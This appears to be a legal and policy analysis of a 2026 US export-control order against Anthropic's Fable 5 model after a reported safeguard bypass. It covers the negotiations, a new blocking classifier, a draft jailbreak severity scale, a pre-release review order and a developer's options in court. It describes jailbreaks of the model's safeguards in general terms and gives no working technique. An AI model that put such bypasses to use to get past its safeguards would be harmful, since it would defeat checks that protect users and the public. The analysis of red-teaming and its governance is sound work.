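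A more informative test would have used the bypass to have Fable 5 look for flaws that Mythos 5 can find and Opus 4.8 cannot. If Fable 5 had found them, the officials would have been right to worry. If its safeguards had stopped it, or it had done no better than Opus 4.8, Anthropic's case would have been much stronger. Anthropic said that the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but did not describe such a test.

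Fable 5's safeguards had weaknesses besides the one Amazon found. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from CNAS, a Washington think tank on security policy, reports, citing Anthropic's own documentation, that AISI built a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer, more autonomous tasks within days. Anthropic maintained that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. AISI's result might have given officials stronger evidence than Amazon's that the safeguards could be broken.

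### How the controls came off

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, June 14. Herrera and Nolan report that the talks had reached an impasse two days later. Press accounts at the time said officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible for any current model.

On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House also wrote to Lutnick asking for the evidence. The government had still given no official explanation, Duncan (2026) reported. In Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (2026), they asked twelve questions and requested answers by June 26. They asked which technical evaluations lay behind the order, who had prepared them, whether the government had held other models to the same standard, and what would persuade it to lift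 the restriction. They also asked whether the developer had been told the factual basis for the concern and given a chance to fix the problem. A developer with a right to contest the finding could have asked most of these questions itself.

On June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions, but his letter did not mention Fable 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The version with fewer safeguards became available again first, which makes sense if the government was relying on knowing who the users were, since it could approve a list of institutions but not the general public.

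Anthropic had to change Fable 5's safeguards. The US official told Axios that Anthropic had wanted to prove it had already resolved everything, but CAISI and the NSA judged its changes inadequate and prompted it to make more. Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier, which the company said blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It said the remaining responses were not detailed enough to help an attacker.

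If the classifier blocked 99% of attempts and each attempt were independent, someone who tried a hundred times would still succeed at least once about 63% of the time. The 99% figure also covers only the technique in Amazon's report, not variations on it. Anthropic admitted that the new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behavior and that any attempt would make the model less useful to defenders. If Anthropic's figures are right, her first prediction was too pessimistic, but the second was at least partly correct.

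Anthropic also reported that CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is hard to reconcile with an order that treated the old safeguards as inadequate, although safeguards can be strong overall and still have a particular gap. Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view and an unnamed official's report that CAISI rejected the first fixes are both weaker evidence than a published evaluation would be.

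Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Lutnick's letter said Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, to cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. He said he based the decision on his department's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The word "now" allowed him to lift the controls without conceding that they had been a mistake.

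Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, defended the order before a House committee on July 14. He said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026). Asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he pointed to CAISI. He also testified that the order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed to, because is-informed letters, unlike export licences, do not require formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. Lifting the order seems to have taken more agreement than imposing it, since the US official told Axios that various agency heads approved Anthropic's changes before the models came back.

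### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Throughout the dispute, the two sides had no agreed way to rate a jailbreak's severity. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The government had given feedback on the scale. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) through CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium) and CJS-3 (high) to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

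An assessor scores the jailbreak on four criteria:

- Capability gain is the uplift that the jailbreak gives an attacker. The top score of 4 is for expert-level output, or output that significantly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
- Breadth is the number of different targets or offensive tasks on which the same technique works. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
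- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public technique gets the full score.

The sum of the scores determines a provisional level, which the assessor can raise, for example if the developer has no quick fix, but can't lower. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring ends at CJS-0, however simple or well known the technique is.

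Anthropic illustrates the first criterion with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw then, the jailbreak would have been serious, because Anthropic assumes no other tool could have found it. The same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today because every scanner can detect the flaw.

On this scale, the Fable 5 dispute depends almost entirely on capability gain. If Anthropic's comparison captured everything the bypass could do, the gain was zero and so was the severity. But if the bypass gave attackers even a modest advantage, its simplicity and the press coverage would have raised its weaponization and discoverability scores. The parties would at least know which experiment to argue about, though the draft does not specify who should run it.

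Developers stand to benefit from a rule that disregards a jailbreak if rival models can do what it unlocks. The rule is reasonable for any single release, but over time each company's releases raise the baseline for the others. A capability rated high one year could be rated informational the next without becoming any less harmful. Amazon's role in the drafting offers some reassurance because Amazon first raised the alarm, but it also sells access to AI models.

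CNAS proposed four somewhat different criteria: how widely a jailbreak works, how dangerous the information it unlocks is, how many people could reproduce it, and its depth, meaning whether it works for one exchange or lasts through a long autonomous task. Depth seems a useful addition because a serious cyberattack usually takes many steps. CNAS also wanted CAISI and the NSA to reproduce each reported jailbreak and try it on models across the industry before the government chose a response.

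### Which parts of a contest took place

Anthropic got informal versions of four of the six parts of a process for contesting a government finding, mostly after its models were offline. It had no independent decision-maker and no way to appeal the technical finding.

The government gave Anthropic poor notice. Anthropic knew about the bypass because Amazon had told it, but the government only made phone calls, set a short deadline and sent a letter without specifics. The R Street Institute, a think tank that criticised the order, also objected that the government had published no criteria. Without them, Anthropic could not tell how serious a jailbreak had to be to justify a recall.

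Disclosure was better by the end. On June 12, Anthropic had to infer which report the order was based on. By June 30, it said it had spent two weeks reviewing the report and evidence with the government and Amazon. It did not say whether officials had shown it the results of the tests they ran before the order.

Retesting was the most developed part of the process. The government tested both the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic ran comparisons on other models. But no neutral body took part, and the public accounts mention no pass mark agreed in advance, so Anthropic had to keep making changes until the agencies were satisfied.

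The questioning took place in a technical discussion. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, met with government specialists and went line by line through how the models behave under stress, a source told Axios. Engineers may find a testing error faster this way than lawyers would in a hearing, but nothing in these accounts suggests that the specialists had to answer Brown's questions or that anyone kept a record that a later reviewer could use.

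Lutnick imposed, eased and then lifted the controls, and said he had acted at President Trump's direction from the start. Nobody outside that chain of command ruled on the evidence. Anthropic complied and negotiated, while one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, went to court, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reported. Legion claimed, among other things, that the order exceeded the government's legal authority, which a judge could decide without considering whether the bypass was dangerous.

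Fable 5 stayed offline for the whole negotiation. Anthropic had recently filed paperwork to list its shares, and its rivals' models were still on sale. The US official told Axios that the company eventually understood that it needed to be on the same side as the government. A developer would have felt the same pressure however strong its technical case, so Anthropic's agreement to change its safeguards is poor evidence that the original finding was right.

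## What can a developer contest under the current US review?

The government used export-control law against Fable 5, but it reviews unreleased models separately under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. The order gives a developer few ways to contest a finding. It does not require officials to give written reasons, and it provides no hearing or appeal. A developer can offer its own evidence, negotiate, or decline to take part.

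### Benchmark, threshold and designation

In the text the White House published, Section 3(a) of the order directs the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to develop a classified benchmarking process for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The agencies are to share "such assessments" with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order gives developers no other claim to data, and officials could comply by sharing full transcripts, a single score or, if they thought it appropriate, nothing. A developer can't tell from a score alone whether the model cheated or whether the test machine contained an exposed password.

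The same agencies set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The threshold is classified too, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), so a developer may not know how far above it a model scored, or whether removing one ability would bring the model below it. *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, contrasts this with the EU, which publishes its classification criteria. The order has no procedure for challenging where the threshold is set.

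The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and, as appropriate, other officials from the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department). The phrase "such a determination" could mean either setting the threshold or labeling a particular model. Cooley takes it to include labeling. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, stresses that the decision belongs to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body like NIST.

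The director does not have to consult the developer or the Commerce Department. Commerce does have a say in designing the process, which the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) identifies as one of the changes from a May draft. But the order never mentions CAISI, Commerce's civilian testing center, as Axios' *AI+ Government* pointed out. A developer can send the NSA a reassuring CAISI evaluation, but the order doesn't require the NSA to read it.

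Section 3(b)(i) comes closest to a right of reply. Under it, developers can "engage the Federal Government" on whether a model under development meets the designation. A company could use those talks to present its own test results before the designation is final. Officials don't have to respond in writing, and the order doesn't say how a developer could get a designation reopened after, for example, retraining the model.

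A developer might also object that a finding is outside the order's scope. Section 3(a) covers only cyber capabilities, so a finding that a model could help someone make a biological weapon would not justify the label. This is a good argument based on the text, but the order does not name anyone independent to hear it.

The developer's best leverage is probably its control over access to the model. The NSA can assess a released model without the developer's help, but it can hardly benchmark an unreleased one it has no way to run.

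### Thirty days of access and the choice of partners

Under section 3(b)(ii), a developer can offer officials early access to a covered model, lasting at most 30 days, ahead of its planned release to "other trusted partners". The access comes with requirements for confidentiality, cybersecurity and the protection of intellectual property. These requirements protect a company's secrets, but they don't help it dispute a result.

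The May draft would have allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to BGR. Companies may well have influenced the review more by lobbying before the signing than through any procedure since.

In the order's text, the 30 days come before release to trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as coming before public release. The order sets no limit on how long a model may then stay with those partners alone, so a developer whose model was stuck at that stage for three months could not invoke the 30-day limit.

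The order also doesn't say how the review ends. It provides for no pass or fail result and doesn't require officials to report to the developer. If officials found something alarming on day 29, the order would give them no power to extend the review or block the release. They would have to persuade the company or use another law, and any real contest would begin at that point. During the review, most of the information goes from the company to the government. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that companies taking part might face more probing questions about a model's architecture, its training data and the results of attacks by their own testers. Officials don't have to explain their tests in return.

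The last step, in section 3(b)(iii), is to "collaborate" with the government on selecting the trusted partners. The developer can presumably argue for a particular customer, but the order sets no selection criteria and gives neither the developer nor a rejected customer a right to reasons or an appeal.

### The clauses on licensing and legal rights

Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. A developer could cite this to rebut an official who claimed that section 3 let him block a release.

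Two later clauses in the order limit how much it helps developers. Section 5(a) leaves intact whatever authority agencies have under other laws, and Commerce used export-control law against Fable 5 ten days after Trump signed the order. Under Section 5(c), the order creates no right, "substantive or procedural", that anyone can enforce against the United States. If the NSA kept a model for 45 days, or refused to explain a designation, the developer could complain that officials had ignored the order, but it would need a claim under some other law to sue.

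### What is known about the unpublished framework

The order left the practical details to a voluntary framework due by August 1. The White House has not published the framework, so what a developer knows about the procedure depends on whether officials invited it to the briefing.

Official statements establish very little. On August 3, a White House official told Axios that the framework was complete by the deadline and that talks about next steps were under way with "many more" companies than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Asked about secrecy, the official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". In September, an official added only that work with industry on implementation was continuing.

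The contents are known only through leaks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on August 4 after officials had briefed companies at the White House, gave this account from several unnamed sources:

- The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but clearly defines neither of those terms.
- It excludes open models, which anyone can download, and disclaims any restriction on them once they are out.
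- During the 30 days, the model sits in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and employees have limited access.
- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, not a single office.

The limit on employees could matter in a dispute. Axios did not specify whose employees it meant, but Protect Democracy, a non-profit that wants the framework published, interprets them as the company's in its court filing, *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026). If that is right, a developer might struggle to repeat the government's test during the weeks when it needed to. Having several reviewers also makes it harder to know whom the developer has to persuade.

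The leaked definition is also broader than the order's benchmark. "National security risks" could include biological weapons, whereas the benchmark is about cyber operations. Without the framework's text, outsiders can't tell whether it goes further than the order or the sources summarised it loosely.

The details may be inexact. Companies had seen a draft and sent back changes, but officials at the August meeting did not let them scan or photograph the final version, according to another Axios *Scoop* (2026) from September 9. Attendees were essentially relying on memory. They still didn't know how to start the process, who would review a model or how to tell whether it was covered. One source described the definition as "you know what I mean". A developer would therefore have trouble quoting the rule it believes officials have broken.

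Companies that did not attend are worse off. Attendees included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms, according to Forlini (2026) in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Other small labs fear that rules shaped by a few dominant firms will entrench those firms, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Developers of open models have a particular reason to want the framework's text, because officials told the industry that they were considering including such models, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* on August 5. A coalition of groups from the left and right has also asked for the framework to be published, according to Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*.

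### The lawsuit over the records

Protect Democracy requested the framework from four federal bodies on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets the public request government records. It also requested records on the participants and the legal basis, and similar records about GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. It sued on September 1. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) calls the system a "secret de facto regulatory regime". It argues that companies cannot know what officials expect of them and that courts "cannot review action they cannot identify". The group proposed that a judge order the agencies to finish searching by September 15 and hand over the records by September 30.

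The answer came in a letter on October 30, and the agencies released nothing. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the government found 30 records totaling 60 pages and claimed that every page was exempt. Reed's *White House withholds AI testing framework records* (2026) gives the same account of the letter. As of November 6, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemption claims in the documents it reviewed.

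The index of withheld records lists a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" dated July 31, which supports the White House's claim to have met its deadline. The only record it lists on the legal basis is a May 24 draft executive order, with some discussion between the National Cyber Director's office and the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law. The other 28 records are emails, and one Commerce Department letter, telling AI labs which trusted partners may use a covered model before its release. The government wants to keep these secret because the names come from confidential customer lists. It seems that labs submit lists of customers and officials decide which customers to clear.

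The government's main ground for withholding the framework is FOIA's Exemption 1, which covers only properly classified information. But the White House official who spoke to Axios in August implied that the framework was unclassified. Either the official spoke imprecisely or someone classified the text later. Protect Democracy also argued that the order classifies only the benchmarking, and that officials had already disclosed the framework to private companies. The government has other grounds, including the confidentiality of presidential communications, so it could lose on classification and still withhold the document.

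A win for Protect Democracy would let developers cite the rules, which they cannot do now. But the group did not ask for the classified benchmarks or thresholds, so a win would not help a company disputing a test result see how the NSA reached it.

Congress might get the text first. Democrats won both chambers in November, and the committee chairs who take over in January have promised to investigate AI companies and the White House's ties to industry, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

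### How GPT-5.6 went through before the framework existed

The withheld emails begin on June 25, five weeks before the date on the framework. On June 26, CNBC reported that OpenAI was limiting its new models to trusted partners at the government's request. The government approved a list of institutions for Anthropic's Mythos 5 the same day, so the first emails could concern either company. In both cases, officials were choosing customers before they had finished writing the procedure for it.

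Protect Democracy said OpenAI's restriction came "without any public order". The group's complaint alleges "on information and belief" that OpenAI negotiated a private agreement with the government, meaning that the plaintiff believes this but has no direct knowledge of it. OpenAI complied but objected to such a process becoming the default. It had no independent body to which it could take a technical dispute.

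GPT-5.6 became public on July 9, 13 days after CNBC's report. For OpenAI, talking to officials was probably faster than any appeal would have been. Companies that wanted GPT-5.6 but were not on the approved list had no comparable way to seek access.

### Is the review voluntary?

The administration's case that the review is voluntary rests on the text. Section 3(c) disclaims licensing, and section 3(b) lists things that developers "would be able to" do. The White House also denied that OpenAI had needed permission for its launch. The Congressional Research Service treated the review as voluntary too, and listed as a possible weakness that major developers could decline to take part, leaving gaps in coverage.

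Critics focus on the pressure on companies to cooperate. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the result a "de facto" licensing system. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that even before the order, AI companies saw cooperation as a way to avoid "more draconian steps". A source familiar with the framework discussions said the framework relied on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces" (Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026)). Allen (2026), writing for Protect Democracy in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, went further and said the executive branch now chooses which companies can release their products and which customers get access. The index of emails is good evidence that the executive branch chooses which customers get access, but it does not show officials refusing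 a release.

In a post that Forlini quoted, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote that "secret, voluntary rules" were no way to regulate the most important technology in the world.

The administration describes the order's requirements correctly, but the critics are probably right that companies do not feel free to refuse. The Fable 5 order showed that the government could take a model off the market within hours, and officials accused Anthropic at the time of failing to honor the executive order. That restriction, however, followed a public release and a reported jailbreak, so it is weak evidence of what would happen to a company that simply declined a pre-release review. If a developer declined and then faced export controls without new evidence of danger, there would be a very strong case for calling the review licensing.

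A developer with a good technical case might be better off under a real licensing system. Such a system would normally have criteria, a deadline and a written refusal, all of which the developer could challenge.

### State laws and the White House accord

The frontier AI laws of California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) do not appear to let a state stop a release as the EU can. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* groups them as transparency laws, which require companies to disclose information rather than seek approval. A developer would therefore have no state finding to contest before release, although it could still face enforcement for breaking its disclosure duties. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is challenging a separate California law on training data as compelled speech, and a broad ruling in its favor could also weaken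 the disclosure duties in all three frontier AI laws.

External auditors may soon give developers another source of evidence. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September. After meeting the administration's AI task force on December 3, they agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by December 31 to monitor model safety, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, and aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by then.

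An auditor who had watched a model for months could be a better witness than an expert the company found after a dispute began. Officials could still object that the company chose and paid the auditor. The milestones the White House announced are all duties for the companies, and none requires the government to consider an auditor's report before acting on its own finding.

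## What would US courts require of the government?

A developer can sue, but what it could make the government prove depends heavily on which law the government used. Under most federal statutes, a judge can review whether an agency had a reasonable basis for its decision. Congress ruled out that review in most export-control cases. In June 2026, Anthropic could therefore have challenged the Commerce Department's power to block foreigners' access to Fable 5, or the order's constitutionality, but probably not officials' interpretation of Amazon's report.

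### What an is-informed letter does

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 governs exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies it through the Export Administration Regulations. Most of these rules are public and apply to every exporter, whereas an is-informed letter privately imposes a licence requirement on one company with immediate effect. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that BIS has fairly regularly used such letters to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. The Fable 5 letter was new in its breadth because it covered every foreign national in the world.

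The letter cited two legal bases, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. One was a rule on military-intelligence users in countries including China, Russia and Venezuela. That rule provides little support for an order against a Canadian programmer unless Commerce can show that Anthropic could not tell Canadian programmers from Chinese intelligence officers.

The other was 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The government must first identify those technologies through an interagency process that includes a public comment period. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress that is-informed letters need no interagency review, but Anthropic could have replied that controls under this section do. Commerce might answer that it listed AI among possible emerging technologies when it asked for public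 comments in 2018, though asking about a whole field falls short of identifying a particular technology in it.

### Is remote use of a model an export?

The "deemed export" rule treats a company's release of controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. An engineer who gives a foreign colleague a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, has probably released technology. Users of Fable 5 sent prompts to Anthropic's computers and got answers back, but they never received the weights.

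Harvard Law Review argues that treating this as a release would stretch the rules considerably. BIS said in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Commerce's best reply is that users can distill a model by sending it huge numbers of questions and training a new model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese laboratories do this. But the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though people can work backwards from it to something like the source code.

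Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, has suggested another theory, that a model's individual answers count as controlled technology if someone needs them to develop a controlled item. Commerce did not rely on this theory in its letter. It would suit a finding of dangerous capability better than the theory Commerce used, because officials would have to name the item the model helps people make. The developer could then test that claim.

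The regulations also exempt software that is already widely available. Harvard Law Review considered this exemption a plausible defence for Anthropic, but it is of little use to a developer that has not yet released its model.

In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, Hoefer (2026) makes a broader objection to how officials are applying export law. That law deals with identifiable transfers from one party to another, and officials are now working out how it applies to a continuously available service through orders instead of rulemaking. Affected companies therefore get no chance to comment first.

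### Which claims the Act keeps out of court

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) is the general law on how US agencies make decisions and how courts review them. It allows a judge to set aside a decision that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", which in practice means that the agency ignored important evidence or failed to explain its reasoning.

Section 4821 of title 50 exempts functions under the Export Control Reform Act from most of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), including its provisions on public comment, formal hearings, and judicial review (sections 701 to 706). If the government makes its finding under the export control law, a developer therefore can't use the APA to argue that ten attempts were too few or that the assessor gave the model too much help.

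Developers can still bring two kinds of claim. The first, that BIS exceeded its powers, is hard to win. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a textile company sued after BIS put it on a trade blacklist over alleged forced labour. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that the company had to show that BIS had violated a clear and mandatory limit in the statute, and refused to block the listing. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court compared claims of this type to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate last throw in American football.

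This standard weakens the argument about remote access. Harvard Law Review calls the legal backing for the Fable 5 order "novel and uncertain". That uncertainty might well be enough for Anthropic to win if a judge were deciding the question afresh, but it would favour the government if Anthropic had to show a plain violation.

The second kind of claim is constitutional. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court refused to read a statute as barring constitutional claims unless Congress had clearly said so, and section 4821 does not mention such claims.

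Companies that BIS accuses of breaking export rules have a stronger right to be heard, because the Act allows a civil penalty only after the company has had the opportunity for a hearing on the record. Anthropic complied with the letter and got no hearing. If it had defied the letter, it could have demanded a trial-type hearing over the fine, although the judge would have considered whether Anthropic broke the order and not necessarily whether the order was justified.

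### The licence application and the internal appeal

A company that receives an is-informed letter can apply for the licence. Parts 750 and 756 of the regulations set out what happens next:

1. BIS has 90 days to decide the application or refer it to the president.
2. If BIS intends to refuse, it must notify the company within five days of that decision. The notice includes the reasons, the legal basis and any changes that would lead BIS to reconsider. It also gives the specific considerations behind the decision, as far as national security permits.
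3. The company has 20 days to reply. Unless BIS tells it within 45 days of the notice that the decision has changed, the refusal becomes final.
4. The company then has 45 days to appeal to the under secretary who runs BIS. He can hold an informal hearing but doesn't have to, and his decision is final. The restriction stays in force during the appeal unless he suspends it.

The notice of intended denial is better than anything Anthropic received on June 12, because it gives reasons that a company can answer, including by offering specific changes. But a company is entitled to the notice only after it has applied for a licence and the government is preparing to deny it.

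Anyone whom a BIS action directly harms can also appeal under part 756, with some exceptions. That wording seems to cover an is-informed letter itself. But Lutnick had signed the Fable 5 letter himself, as Mayer Brown noted, and an appeal would have gone to Kessler, who works for him.

The timetable is also too slow for a model release. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, less than the time allowed to reply to a notice of intended denial.

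### A customer's lawsuit

Anthropic did not sue over the letter, but Legion LegalTech, a US company that makes software for lawyers, did on June 23. Legion has Canadian developers who work from Canada. It said losing Fable 5 had caused "immediate, irreparable and existential" harm, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. It asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction, The Next Web (2026) reported.

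Legion argues that the order exceeded the government's powers because no export classification covers access to cloud-hosted models, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. It also invokes a limit in a separate emergency-powers statute that protects "informational materials". Harvard Law Review describes this limit as reflecting the First Amendment's protection of free speech, but Legion did not bring a First Amendment claim as such, according to the news outlet SAN (2026).

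Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, which gives the government a good argument that there is nothing left to decide. Legion could answer that he reserved the right to reimpose them, and that an order lasting 18 days will always expire before a court can rule. Federal courts sometimes hear cases for the second reason, but they generally want some likelihood that the plaintiff will face the same problem again.

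A customer can be more willing to sue than a developer that needs officials' goodwill for its next model. While Legion was suing, Anthropic's spokesperson said the company was "grateful to the administration". But a customer is poorly placed to challenge the technical finding because it has no logs, test results or access to the model's internals.

### What due process would require

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take away a person's liberty or property "without due process of law", and companies count as persons for this purpose. How much process the government owes depends on *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), in which a man named George Eldridge lost his disability benefits without a prior hearing. The Supreme Court told judges to weigh three factors:

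- the private interest that the government's action affects;
- the risk that the existing procedure will produce a wrong decision, and how much additional safeguards would probably help;
- the government's interest, including the cost and burden of those safeguards.

A developer whose release is blocked has a strong private interest, since winning later will not restore the time it lost to competitors. A judge might still give this interest less weight than Eldridge's disability benefits, because most large developers can survive a delay.

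The second factor probably helps the developer most. A debatable scoring rule or a password accidentally left on a test machine can completely change a result, and disclosing logs and running a retest would expose many such problems with little effort.

But Eldridge lost. The Court thought a written procedure was reliable enough because disability decisions usually rested on "routine, standard, and unbiased" reports by medical specialists, and he could get a full hearing afterwards. A developer can fairly argue that tests of frontier models are neither routine nor standard. The government can reply that the tests still produce technical evidence, which experts can dispute in writing, and that cross-examination is more useful when a case depends on whether a witness is lying.

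On the third factor, officials would cite the risks of severe harm and of exposing secret tests. In an emergency, courts have long let governments act before holding a hearing. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court allowed a city to seize food it considered rotten without first giving the owner a hearing. This reasoning suited Fable 5, which was already in public use, better than it would suit an unreleased model. If a developer agrees to withhold the model for two weeks, holding a hearing during that time puts the public in no more danger than before.

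A court that agreed with the developer on most of these points would probably require notice, a usable summary of the evidence and a chance to reply in writing before a ban, with a fuller review soon afterwards. It would be less likely to require a trial-type hearing before the ban.

### Does a developer have a protected interest before it has a licence?

The government can try to avoid the Mathews factors by arguing that a blocked developer has lost nothing the Fifth Amendment protects. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), the Supreme Court held that a property interest in a benefit requires a legitimate claim of entitlement to it, not just a hope of receiving it. On this view, a company without a required licence only hopes to get one. Export law strengthens the argument, because the Court said in 1904 that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations.

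In *Governing AI R&D*, a study of the legal risks to AI regulation, Mark and Scher (2025) call due-process concerns about a licensing system for models "negligible". They still advise regulators to define what entitlement a developer has and when it begins.

The argument is much weaker under present law because, as the White House itself maintains, US developers don't need a federal licence to release a model at home. An order blocking a release therefore takes away a freedom the company already has, rather than denying it a benefit it has requested, and may also prevent it from carrying out contracts with its customers. In *Ralls* (2014), the D.C. Circuit rejected a similar argument that a company had forfeited its protection by not seeking security clearance before a purchase.

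A developer could also base a challenge on harm to its reputation. In August 2026, a federal judge held that Anthropic had a protected interest in its good name and in competing for government contracts, after officials publicly labelled it an "adversary", according to National Law Review's *Anthropic v. DoW*. A developer could make the same argument if officials announced that its model was dangerous. Its claim would be weaker if they sent the finding in a private letter, unless the letter became public.

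If Congress creates a licensing system, the law's wording will largely determine whether developers are entitled to approval. A developer whose model meets the stated criteria would have an entitlement if the law says the regulator "shall" approve such models. If the law says only that the regulator "may" approve models it considers safe, the developer might not have an entitlement and would then need to rely on other interests, such as its existing contracts.

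### Is a model speech?

Developers may also have a claim under the First Amendment, where courts have been much stricter with the government. Of all restrictions on speech, judges are least willing to accept prior restraints, which stop speech before it happens. But a developer first has to show that the government is restricting speech.

The closest precedent comes from the 1990s, when the government classed strong encryption as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, and the rules required him to register as an arms dealer and get a licence. A federal judge ruled that his source code was speech. In 1999, a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, held that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. The full court then withdrew the panel's opinion and agreed to rehear the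 case, but the government loosened the rules before the rehearing. According to SAN, the case ended a few years later on a technicality, without a final appellate ruling.

*Bernstein* is therefore persuasive authority at most. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, and that ruling still stands in its region. The court also recognised that code performs functions as well as expressing ideas, and that the government has more room to regulate those functions.

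No court has settled whether the First Amendment protects model weights. Weights are harder to defend as speech than source code, because nobody can read billions of numbers the way programmers read code. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. Rozenshtein also sees no reason why it should automatically protect the distribution of weights.

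A developer may do better by focusing on the model's answers, which are ordinary text. Users have a right to receive information, and an official who bans a model because of what it says about chemistry is arguably judging content. But in 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to accept that the output of Character.AI's chatbots was speech. The argument is also weaker for a model that breaks into networks by itself than for a chemistry tutor, because breaking into networks looks much more like conduct.

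If a court did find a prior restraint on speech, *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) would become important. Maryland required cinemas to submit films to a censorship board before showing them. The Supreme Court struck down the system because it lacked three safeguards:

1. The censor has to go to court and prove that the law does not protect the film.
2. Any restraint before the court rules has to be brief and do no more than preserve the status quo.
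3. The court has to reach a final decision promptly.

Applying these safeguards to a model would reverse the position under export law. Officials would have to sue within days and prove their case to a judge, including defending their test results, and the developer would not have to sue first. The 1999 *Bernstein* panel found the encryption rules defective because they lacked such safeguards. BIS had 90 days to decide or refer an application, but the president had no deadline after a referral, and the applicant could not challenge a final refusal in court.

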